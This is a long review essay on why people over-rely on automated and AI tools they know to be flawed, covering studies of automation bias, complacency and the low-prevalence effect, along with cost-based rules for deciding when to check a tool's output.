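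The first answers matter more because they show what the participants could do alone. The accuracy of these answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so the participants did form independent judgements. In the later blocks, their first answers were more accurate than the final answers they submitted after seeing the AI's.

They may have given up good answers because they blamed themselves for the disagreements. In the group that answered first, confidence in their own classifications had fallen significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues describe this as confidence declining faster than trust. The difference was mainly in timing, since across all participants confidence in the assisted answers and trust in the AI both fell by about a third of a point overall on five-point scales.

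It was reasonable for participants to doubt themselves first, because the researchers had told them before they started that the AI was 96 percent accurate in validation. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 percent of heart sounds right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the 96 percent figure holds, she and the AI will disagree on about 22 percent of sounds, and the AI will be right in about 86 percent of those disagreements, so she will be right more often if she defers to it.

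In the last block, though, the same doctor would disagree with the AI on about eight sounds out of ten, which would be extremely unlikely if the AI were still 96 percent accurate. She could in principle have detected the malfunction from the number of disagreements alone. But she would have had to keep a rough count while concentrating on each sound, and she was never told which of her answers were right.

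The experiment is also limited as evidence about people who know a tool's flaws. Participants were given the 96 percent figure and the AI's sensitivity and specificity, which implied that it was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a murmur. They learned nothing about the conditions in which it would fail. A doctor who knew that the system failed with a certain kind of recording might have done much better.

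The study was also a weak test of expertise. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average. Work experience did not change the results, but with so few experienced doctors, from a mix of specialties, the study could have detected only a large difference.

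### Doctors without relevant knowledge

Medical training might also make people more careful with evidence, even where they have no special knowledge of the case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested doctors on a fictional disease and a fictional drug, so that they could not answer from experience. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors each saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

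The labels were meaningless, since patients in both groups had a 70 percent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 percent chance without it. The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. The same researchers had found this pattern among anonymous internet users in an earlier study.

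The doctors' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 48 percent of the rest, because fewer of the rest received the drug. A doctor who noticed only how many patients in each group got better would have seen results that seemed to confirm the AI's labels. To discover the error, she had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

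Doctors learn to make comparisons of that kind, but the training did not protect them here. They did the task online, with fictional patients, and might take more care in a clinic. Still, the result suggests that the experienced radiologists resisted false suggestions more because they knew what they were looking at than because of a professional habit of scepticism.

### Experts who reject good advice

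An expert usually has her own answer to compare with the tool's. This helps her when the tool is wrong, but it can also lead her to reject a correct answer in favor of her own wrong one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

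Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. The term became widely known through *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants chose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also watched it outperform the person. The participants who listened to heart sounds had no feedback showing them the AI's errors, which may be one reason their trust fell so little as the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

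Radiologists appear to underuse AI too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while additional information about the patient did. They attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own reading.

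The second mistake matters because a radiologist and an AI program that examine the same image may respond to the same misleading shadow. Suppose either reading alone would raise the odds of disease from even to four to one, or 80 percent. If the two readings were independent, their agreement would raise the odds to sixteen to one, or 94 percent. If both rest on the same shadow, the second reading adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to 80 percent. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too sure whenever the AI agrees with her.

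Radiologists can give AI too little weight and still follow many of its wrong suggestions, as they did in the mammography experiment. Someone who gives a tool half the weight it deserves still moves towards its answer when it is wrong, and gets only part of the benefit when it is right. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

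A trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that experts can leave much of a tool's benefit unused. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, and some of the doctors had access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The researchers did not measure why the doctors gained so little. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions.

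The most detailed record of experts both accepting and rejecting AI answers comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). In its two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI teammates of varying quality. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent, so on the whole the players used the AI very well.

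Gor and colleagues found that teams missed correct help more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer, at rates of 3.9 percent and 1.7 percent. Both rates are low, but when one AI system shared the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time. Having their own answer confirmed seems to have persuaded them to keep it, as the findings on radiologists would predict.

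The 1.7 percent leaves out most of the wrong answers that teams accepted. On about half the questions, the players had no answer or little confidence in one. They then took an AI answer 96.3 percent of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4 percent of these cases, so they accepted a wrong answer on roughly one in eight of all questions. These cases count as overreliance, but it is hard to blame the players, because they had nothing better to offer and lost no points for a wrong answer in this part of the game.

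Teams of middling skill struck the best balance in relying on the AI, while one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied on it too much. In another part of the game, teams could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. The exception was another strong team, which silenced its AI teammates too readily. With only nine teams, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the finding about professional forecasters.

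### Which errors expertise reduces

The clearest benefit of subject expertise is fewer commission errors when the expert can check a specific claim against evidence in front of her. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the task. Very experienced radiologists misrated about a third fewer mammograms than beginners when both were given a wrong suggestion. Senior residents made about 80 percent fewer management errors than junior residents when the risk estimate was misleading, but part of that gap reflects the juniors' weaker knowledge, since they also made more errors when the estimate was suitable.

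There is no comparable evidence that expertise reduces omission errors. When using the AI, the breast-screening readers missed many cancers that they could find without it, and nobody has shown in these experiments that a more expert group would have missed fewer. Experience did not help in the heart-sound experiment either, though it included too few experienced doctors to settle the question.

The evidence conflicts most on whether experts are more discerning than other people or just harder to persuade. In the mammography experiment, experienced radiologists rejected more of the bad suggestions without rejecting more of the good ones. The professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight and lost accuracy. The difference may depend on what the expert can check. A radiologist who disagrees with a suggestion can look at the image again, but a forecaster can't check the outcome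 in advance, so she has only her confidence in her own judgement to weigh against the algorithm's advice.

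## Why does knowledge of a flaw fail to guide the decision at hand?

Even when a radiologist can look at an image again, she has to remember that the AI's suggestion in front of her could be wrong. Then she has to look in the right place, notice what is there, and prefer her own reading if it conflicts with the AI's. Her knowledge of the flaw can fail to affect her decision at any of these steps, and psychologists have proposed explanations for the failures at most of them. These explanations call for different remedies, because a radiologist who has no time to look needs different help from one who looks and sees what she expected to see.

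### Attention goes elsewhere

The simplest explanation is that people are busy with something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. For four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

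Participants using an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant detected 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those using one whose reliability varied detected 82 percent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected nearly all the malfunctions that either routine missed.

The malfunctions were easy enough to see. People with two manual tasks needed attention for them and apparently took it from the part of the job that never seemed to change. A good record can't fully explain this, because some of the constant routines were unreliable.

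If this explanation is right, people will catch more errors when they have fewer competing tasks or when the tool's performance visibly varies. Both remedies are hard to put into practice. Employing a person only to watch a machine saves little labour, and a law firm would not want a research tool that periodically became less reliable. The explanation also fits cockpit work better than office work. It accounts well for the flight-simulator students, who missed unannounced events while they were busy with a joystick, but less well for the Alabama attorney, who had days or weeks to write his reply.

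### Rare errors are easy to miss

Failures are harder to catch when they are rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave each participant one failure to detect in a half-hour session. People who also had manual tasks were more likely to miss it than people who only monitored the automation, and they did worse when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

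People miss a target more often when it is rare, even when no tool is involved. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other items. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Specialists show this prevalence effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert readers examine the same breast cancers in their clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a test where it was common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the test.

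None of these experiments had people search for a tool's errors. But errors are also rare in a good tool's output, so a reviewer will probably miss a larger share of them as the tool improves.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine what changes when targets become rare. Sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from anything else, did not reliably change. The criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target, shifted a great deal, so people who rarely met a target became much readier to say there was none. Experts and novices did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller than the average suggests, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

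When errors are rare, it can be sensible for a reviewer to apply a stricter criterion before flagging one. Suppose her impression of each output works like a score, averaging 0 for sound outputs and 3 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If half the outputs are false, she makes the fewest mistakes by flagging everything above 1.5, and she misses about 7 percent of the errors. If only ten outputs in a thousand are false, the same threshold would catch about nine of them but raise 66 false alarms. The threshold that minimises mistakes is then 1.5 plus a third of the natural logarithm of 99 (the odds against an error), or about 3. With that threshold, she raises about one false alarm and misses half the errors.

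That standard is wrong wherever a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening or a court filing. A reviewer in such a job needs to keep flagging things that usually turn out to be fine, even though people who miss 30 percent of rare targets are rather cautious by that standard.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A lawyer who often catches invented cases might likewise remain poor at catching false quotations if her tool rarely produces them.

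Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people fall into a rhythm of quick "no" answers and often notice a mistake just after making it, so letting them correct their last answer removes most misses of rare targets. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) reported that people still missed many rare targets in baggage images when they could correct themselves. The chance to correct an answer probably helps most when the error is obvious once seen, and a fabricated citation usually isn't obvious.

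If rarity is the problem, the natural remedy is to plant more errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and showed its position afterwards. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os.

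Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students who mostly met one planted letter looked earlier at items resembling it but did not inspect more items before giving up. This does not fit well with the finding that prevalence works through the criterion, though the difference may depend on the task. Seeded errors (known errors placed among a tool's outputs to test reviewers) should therefore cover every failure mode that matters. Planting only invented cases could leave a reviewer just as likely to overlook a real case cited for the wrong point.

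### Looking without taking in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) logged which information people opened before they accepted or rejected a tool's diagnosis. They found that opening the right information is often not enough to catch a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The students learned to diagnose faults from readings that they had to click to open. Most of them then worked with an automatic aid that named each fault. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

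The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 students had opened all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual.

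In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower than normal. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

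Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The false reports resemble the pilots' phantom memories of a fire, except that here a computer log proves that the students had opened the reading. Their memory could still have changed just after they decided. But the students in the first experiment who opened everything and followed the aid hadn't paused over the contradictory readings, which suggests that they never registered the contradiction.

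One of the 88 students followed the aid but afterward correctly reported all the contradictory readings. He could not give a clear reason for following it. He is the closest example in the earlier experiments of someone who has evidence that an output is wrong, understands that evidence, and accepts the output anyway.

Requiring reviewers to open the source would not have helped the students who had already opened it. This explanation suggests using checks that people can't complete without taking in the information, such as writing down the nitrogen flow or copying out the sentence in a case that supports the claim. Manzey and colleagues did not test such a check, and people could presumably learn to do it mechanically too.

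### Doubting oneself instead of the tool

A person can also take in the evidence, reach the right answer, and then give it up. One reason may be anchoring, in which a number or answer that someone has just seen pulls her own estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that warning people about anchoring did not get rid of it, so anchoring is a plausible explanation for why warnings about AI fail.

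Unlike a spin of the wheel, a tool's output usually carries information. The pathologists who ended up halfway between their own estimate and the AI's may have been anchored, or they may have sensibly averaged two opinions. To tell which, a researcher would have to show people an output they knew was worthless and see whether their estimates still shifted toward it.

Self-doubt is another explanation. When a person and a tool disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. The participants who listened to heart sounds lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the failing AI. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe deference as the result of weighing trust in oneself against trust in the tool. They also argue that people may rely on a tool they distrust if the case is uncertain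 and they have nothing better to go on. Their breast screening research found signs of this with cancers that were hard to detect.

The screening software that Alberdi and colleagues studied was meant only to draw attention to areas a reader might overlook. But a reader who knows that it marks most cancers can reasonably take the absence of a mark as some evidence that a faint shadow is harmless. Working alone, she might have recalled the patient as a precaution. With the software, she waits to see whether it marks the shadow, and when it doesn't, she lets the patient go. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold. It doesn't require great faith in the software, and it could improve her decisions overall while causing her to miss some cancers she would have acted on alone.

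Asking people to answer before they see the tool's output should help if the problem is anchoring, because they form a judgement before the output can influence it. It may achieve little if the problem is self-doubt, because they still see that the tool disagrees and give way. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, which fits self-doubt better than anchoring. If self-doubt is the cause, the remedy would be to show people how accurate they and the tool have each been on similar cases.

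Alberdi and colleagues warned that making a reader commit to a provisional decision adds to her workload, so it may worsen the shortage of time and attention that causes other misses.

### Carelessness that nothing corrects

If a tool is right 19 times in 20, skipping a check usually does no harm, and the person who skipped it may never hear about the errors she missed. Each uneventful use makes the next check seem less necessary. Some psychologists call the result learned carelessness.

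In the second capsule experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session, and the other half saw none until the end. When the aid gave its final wrong diagnosis, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. All of them had received the same warning, so seeing one failure reduced their reliance on the aid beyond any effect of the warning.

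An early failure also changed students' behaviour for longer than it changed their trust. Students who saw the aid fail early rated it as less trustworthy, and their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they kept checking more thoroughly, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings compared with 92 percent among the other students. A questionnaire at the end of the session would have missed much of the failure's effect.

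The evidence that carelessness grows with uneventful use is weaker. If it did, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have followed the wrong one more often than students who had seen five. Among those with no earlier failure, 3 of 22 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses and 6 of 22 after five. That difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of the predicted one. Manzey and colleagues point out that careless habits develop over months or years at work, and their longest session lasted about two hours.

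The search experiments suggest that giving reviewers feedback on every case could make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In Lyu and colleagues' *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of identifying cancerous blood cells, both experts and novices became more reluctant to report rare targets when they had such feedback, and neither group reliably did so without it.

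These results are compatible if people's checking depends on how common they think errors are. Seeing a failure raises that estimate, and a long run of "correct, nothing there" feedback lowers it. Becker and colleagues similarly concluded that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback is not essential. Other researchers got people to report more cancers in a mammography task by exaggerating how many cancers those people had missed. This would probably stop working once reviewers found out they were being lied to.

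In the capsule, the warning light stayed on after a wrong repair, so students discovered the aid's errors within about a minute. A lawyer gets no such signal when a citation is wrong, and by the time someone else looks it up, the brief is already in court.

### Complacency and bias in a single model

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey tried to fit most of these findings together by treating complacency and automation bias as two results of the same shortage of attention. Their model starts with a person's readiness to leave a tool unchecked, which depends on her attitudes and experience and on how reliable and consistent the tool has been. When other tasks compete for her attention, that readiness leads her to check less, or to check without much thought. This has no consequences while the tool is right, but when the tool fails,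 the lapse leads to an omission error if it gave no alert and to a commission error if it gave wrong advice.

The model also contains two feedback loops. Uneventful use makes a person more ready to leave the tool unchecked, and noticing a failure makes them less so. In the second capsule experiment, only the effect of noticing a failure was clear.

The model plausibly explains why knowing about a flaw has so little effect. A belief that the tool can fail is only one influence on a person's readiness to leave it unchecked, and it acts well before she checks it or doesn't. By then, workload and hours of smooth running can outweigh that belief. This would explain why the flight-simulator students who thought their aid failed more often followed only somewhat fewer of its errors.

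Inattention explains most of the errors in the capsule experiments. In the second one, ten of the 11 students who followed the aid had either left readings unopened or failed to take them in. Inattention doesn't explain why the heart-sound participants, who listened and gave a correct answer, then changed it. The review allows for this to some extent by treating automation bias as partly a matter of decision-making. But its model includes so many personal, situational and technical influences that it can fit almost any result.

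The review also states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That seems too pessimistic if a partial reduction is useful, since errors fell from nine to two among 44 people in Manzey's own later experiment.

### Is knowing half the battle?

Knowledge often fails to change behaviour, and not only when people use automation. The psychologist Laurie Santos and the philosopher Tamar Gendler named this the "G.I. Joe fallacy" in 2014, after the 1980s American cartoon whose episodes ended with a short lesson and the line "knowing is half the battle". They argue that it is usually much less than half. A shopper who knows that $19.99 is almost the same as $20 still feels that it is a better deal. On their view, people act well mostly through habits and arranging their surroundings, so telling them about a bias is only a small part of helping them avoid it.

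This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out why the knowledge fails. *G.I. Joe Phenomena* (Kristal and Santos, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of bias. Encapsulated biases persist even while a person is thinking about them, as a visual illusion does. Knowledge would correct attentional biases if it came to mind at the right time. Most of the capsule students' errors look attentional, but anchoring looks closer to an encapsulated bias, since people still show it after being warned.

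Someone who knows that two lines in an illusion are equal has the right answer however they look, but a lawyer who knows her chatbot's error rate still doesn't know whether a particular citation is correct. If she cites a false case, she may have failed to apply what she knew, or she may have lacked the knowledge that would have helped. Only failing to apply what she knew is an example of the G.I. Joe fallacy. The flight-simulator students are a fairly clear example of the fallacy, because they knew that the gauges were always right and only had to glance at them.

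Warnings and direct experience also had different effects, a distinction lost in the slogan "knowing is half the battle." After a warning, 9 of 44 students still followed the capsule aid's error, but seeing the aid fail once nearly eliminated the problem. Experiencing a failure may therefore be most of what people need to avoid such errors, at least in the short term.

### Alief

Gendler's earlier paper *Alief and Belief* (2008) proposes an explanation for why people react in ways that conflict with what they know. It describes visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who are sure that it will hold them but tremble when they step onto it. Gendler attributes this to an "alief", an automatic association that links how something appears with a feeling and an urge to act. Here, the sight of a long drop is linked with fear and an urge to get off. Unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence,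 at least when people are reasonable, aliefs respond to appearances and habit, so they can survive evidence that the person fully accepts.

Gendler did not develop this account for tools, but it extends naturally to them. A pilot who believes that one fire message isn't enough reason to shut down an engine could still feel alarm and an urge to shut it down when the message appears on the cockpit display. A lawyer who reads fluent legal prose with a case name and a page number could feel that the matter is settled, because throughout her career text like that has come from people who looked things up.

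Two results from the capsule experiments fit this account well. A warning had not changed what students did, but one failure did, as one would expect if the response comes from experience. Students also kept checking more carefully after their stated trust had recovered, so the habit and the opinion evidently changed at different speeds. A simpler possible explanation is an ordinary change of belief, in which students learned from the failure that errors were more likely than they had assumed.

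A visitor on the walkway also feels a conflict between what she believes and what she wants to do, but the people who followed a tool's errors mostly showed no sign of one. The capsule students didn't slow down, and the pilots remembered evidence that agreed with their decision. An alief might work without any felt conflict, but then it would be hard to detect except through the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Some philosophers doubt the category is needed at all. Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, argues that aliefs with enough content to explain what people do are hard to distinguish from beliefs.

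If the account is right, the remedy is for a reviewer to practice on convincing false outputs until fluent text no longer makes her feel safe.

### Trust as not asking

In the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account, a person's knowledge of a flaw can go unused even when nothing competes with it. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he observes that people trust things as well as other people. A climber can rely on a rope while worrying about it and inspecting it at every ledge. She trusts it, in Nguyen's sense, when she stops asking whether it will hold. This trust is a disposition to leave a question closed and to dismiss it if it comes up.

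Nguyen thinks people cannot do without this unquestioning attitude. Nobody has time to question every rope, map and memory, and people can think about other things only if they leave most of these unquestioned. He compares a trusted object to a part of oneself, since people treat a familiar phone or search engine much as they treat their own memory. The same attitude makes them vulnerable, because an error in something they no longer question can go unnoticed for a long time.

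This kind of trust differs from the expectation of good performance that questionnaires measure, which partly explains why people rely on tools they know to be flawed. The flight-simulator students could think that their aid was often wrong and still not ask whether each new directive was wrong. The capsule students are an even better example. They opened every reading and absorbed none of them, continuing to check after they had stopped asking the question the check was meant to answer.

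The explanation is circular, though, if the only evidence that people weren't questioning the tool is that they followed its errors. The time students spent on each reading might provide independent evidence, since only those who caught the error slowed down.

Nguyen's account fits easily with the attentional model, since it explains why a sensible person would direct her attention as the model describes. His account competes more directly with Gendler's. Suppose someone asks a reviewer, just as she is about to accept an output, whether this particular one might be wrong. The question should largely solve the problem if it just hadn't occurred to her, but it should help less if an automatic response is pulling her towards acceptance.

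The evidence is mixed. When asked on a questionnaire how many signs of fire they needed, the pilots answered correctly, but by then no alarm was sounding. The heart-sound participants who answered first had to confront every disagreement with the AI, yet they still gave up good answers for bad ones in the later blocks. That isn't clear evidence of alief either, since they had been given good reason to defer.

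## When is it reasonable to rely on a tool that is known to fail?

Why people skip a check is a separate question from whether they should have made it. Someone who knows that a tool fails can still be right to accept its output without checking it, because checks take time and most checks of a good tool find nothing. A doctor who believed the heart-sound AI was 96 percent accurate had good reason to defer to it, even when she would have been right without it.

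### A rule for checking

Suppose an output has a chance p of being wrong. A check costs c and has a chance d of catching the error if there is one. An error that gets through causes a loss L. On average, then, a check prevents a loss of p × d × L, and it is worth making when

p × d × L > c

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. It assumes that errors take no time or money to fix once found, and that a check never leads anyone to reject a sound output.

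Suppose a paralegal uses an AI tool to pull the renewal dates out of 1,000 contracts (the figures are invented). Comparing a date with the contract takes five minutes and catches 80 percent of errors. Each wrong date she misses adds ten hours (600 minutes) of work later. If the tool gets 2 percent of dates wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 minutes, so she should check every date. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, she shouldn't check any, because a check saves an average of 2.4 minutes but takes five.

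| Tool's error rate | What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Errors that slip through | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Everything | 5,000 | 4 | 7,400 |
| 2% | Nothing | 0 | 20 | 12,000 |
| 0.5% | Everything | 5,000 | 1 | 5,600 |
| 0.5% | Nothing | 0 | 5 | 3,000 |

If she follows the rule, four errors go uncaught with the worse tool and five with the better one, but the better tool still saves her 4,400 minutes. A manager who counted only the errors might think she had become careless.

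With these figures, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 1 percent, but that threshold depends heavily on d. If she were tired and caught only 40 percent of errors, checking would not be worthwhile even at a 2 percent error rate. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so d probably falls as a tool improves, which further weakens the case for checking. For the operator in Bainbridge's process plant, d is close to zero, so telling the operator to check the computer's decisions achieves almost nothing, however often the computer is wrong.

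The Alabama attorney can't defend himself this way. If his time was worth $300 an hour, a five-minute lookup cost him $25. Suppose a lookup catches 80 percent of false citations and only one false citation in ten leads to a penalty like his $17,200. Looking up every citation would still have saved him money on average if more than about 2 percent of the tool's citations were false, even ignoring the harm to his clients. The citation that opposing counsel had already challenged was almost certainly false.

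### Knowing where the errors are

Now suppose four of the better tool's five errors are in the 100 contracts with handwritten amendments, which the paralegal can recognise at a glance. A check on one of those is worth 19.2 minutes, and a check on any other contract is worth about half a minute. If she checks only the amended contracts, she spends 500 minutes and lets 1.8 errors through on average. Together, the checks and the remaining errors take up 1,580 minutes, about half the time lost if she checks nothing.

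Knowing where errors fall can be much more useful than knowing how common they are. Suppose someone reviewing contracts with a tool thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.5 percent. If she can't find out which, she should check everything, for an average total of 6,500 minutes. Learning the rate would reduce that to 5,200, because she could stop checking if it were 0.5 percent. Learning instead that 80 percent of the errors are in amended contracts would reduce it to 3,200. She would then check only the amended contracts at either rate, so learning the rate as well wouldn't change what she does.

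This depends on the errors being strongly clustered in contracts that are easy to identify. At the 0.5 percent rate, the amended contracts would have to contain more than about a fifth of the errors for checking them to be worthwhile. If she needed more than about 85 seconds per contract to identify the amended ones, the effort of sorting would outweigh the savings.

She also needs p to stay constant. Someone who checks nothing won't notice if the tool gets worse, as the heart-sound AI did. Checking 50 dates at random would take her about four hours, and if the error rate had risen to 10 percent, she would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one error. A few checks are therefore worthwhile even when the errors they catch wouldn't be enough to justify the time.

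### When someone else bears the loss

So far the paralegal has borne the losses from her own mistakes. Suppose instead that a wrong date wastes 6,000 minutes, ten times as much, and that a client loses all of that time. With the better tool, a five-minute check now prevents an average loss of 24 minutes. Counting everyone's time, and ignoring the clustering for now, she should check everything, which brings the total time spent and lost to 11,000 minutes. But checking saves her no time, so if she considers only her own time, she checks nothing and her clients lose 30,000 minutes.

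Her choice not to check every contract is rational for her but bad overall. Telling her more about the tool's flaws would not change it, because she already knows the error rate. Checking every contract would be in her own interest only if she bore at least about a fifth of the loss.

But if she knows about the handwritten amendments, she needs far less incentive to check. Checking an amended contract prevents an average loss of 192 minutes, so she would check those contracts if she bore just 3 percent of the loss. The total would fall to 11,300 minutes, nearly as low as if she checked everything. Knowing when a tool fails and bearing a small share of the loss therefore work much better together than either does alone.

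The mismatch can also cause too much checking. A reviewer who takes the blame for every missed error but not for delays will check outputs that aren't worth checking, or refuse to use a good tool. Employers largely determine which of these positions a reviewer is in.

### How suspicious should an output look?

A reviewer usually has some impression of an output before she decides whether to check it. Signal detection theory, which describes how to decide between two possibilities on noisy evidence, gives the point at which that impression should make her look. She should check when

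likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × c / (dL − c)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable her impression would be if the output were false than if it were sound. The first term on the right is the odds that an output is sound, so the threshold rises as errors become rarer. The second term compares the loss from a needless check with the net benefit of checking a false output.

With the paralegal's original figures, the second term is 5/475, or 1/95. At a 2 percent error rate, the odds are 49 to 1 and the ratio must exceed about 0.5, so she should check everything except dates that look clearly right. At 0.5 percent, the odds are 199 to 1 and the ratio must exceed about 2.1, so she should check only dates that look distinctly wrong.

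False outputs often look much like sound ones. Suppose her impressions of the two overlap heavily, with averages only one standard deviation apart. With the best threshold for the 2 percent rate, she checks 88 percent of the false dates and 56 percent of the sound ones. With the best threshold for the 0.5 percent rate, she checks 41 percent of the false dates and 11 percent of the sound ones. At the lower rate, an observer would see her accept most of the tool's errors unchecked, although she is keeping the combined loss from errors and checking as low as her impressions allow. If each error caused ten times the loss, she should go back to checking nearly everything.

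Many tools are alarms with adjustable thresholds, and the setting affects which of their outputs deserve doubt. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The simple on-off alert was right 75 percent of the time in both experiments. At a neutral setting, 22 percent of its alarms were false, and there was a real conflict in 29 percent of the cases where it stayed silent. At a more sensitive setting, 28 percent of its alarms were false, but there was a conflict in only 18 percent of the cases where it stayed silent.

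A pilot who knew only that the alert was right three times in four would have no reason to treat the two settings differently. If she also knows which setting is more sensitive, she should be slower to act on its alarms and can watch the traffic less while it is silent. The pilots seem to have adjusted in roughly this way, since those with the sensitive alert complied less readily and steered better. But the two settings were tested in separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of this.

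### Is complacency a fault?

Judging whether an operator was complacent requires knowing how much monitoring the situation called for. A missed failure doesn't prove the operator was complacent, because even the best checking policy misses some failures.

Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" in 2000 because it blames the operator. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A designer who makes a check slow or unreliable raises c or lowers d, and an operator who then checks less may be responding sensibly.

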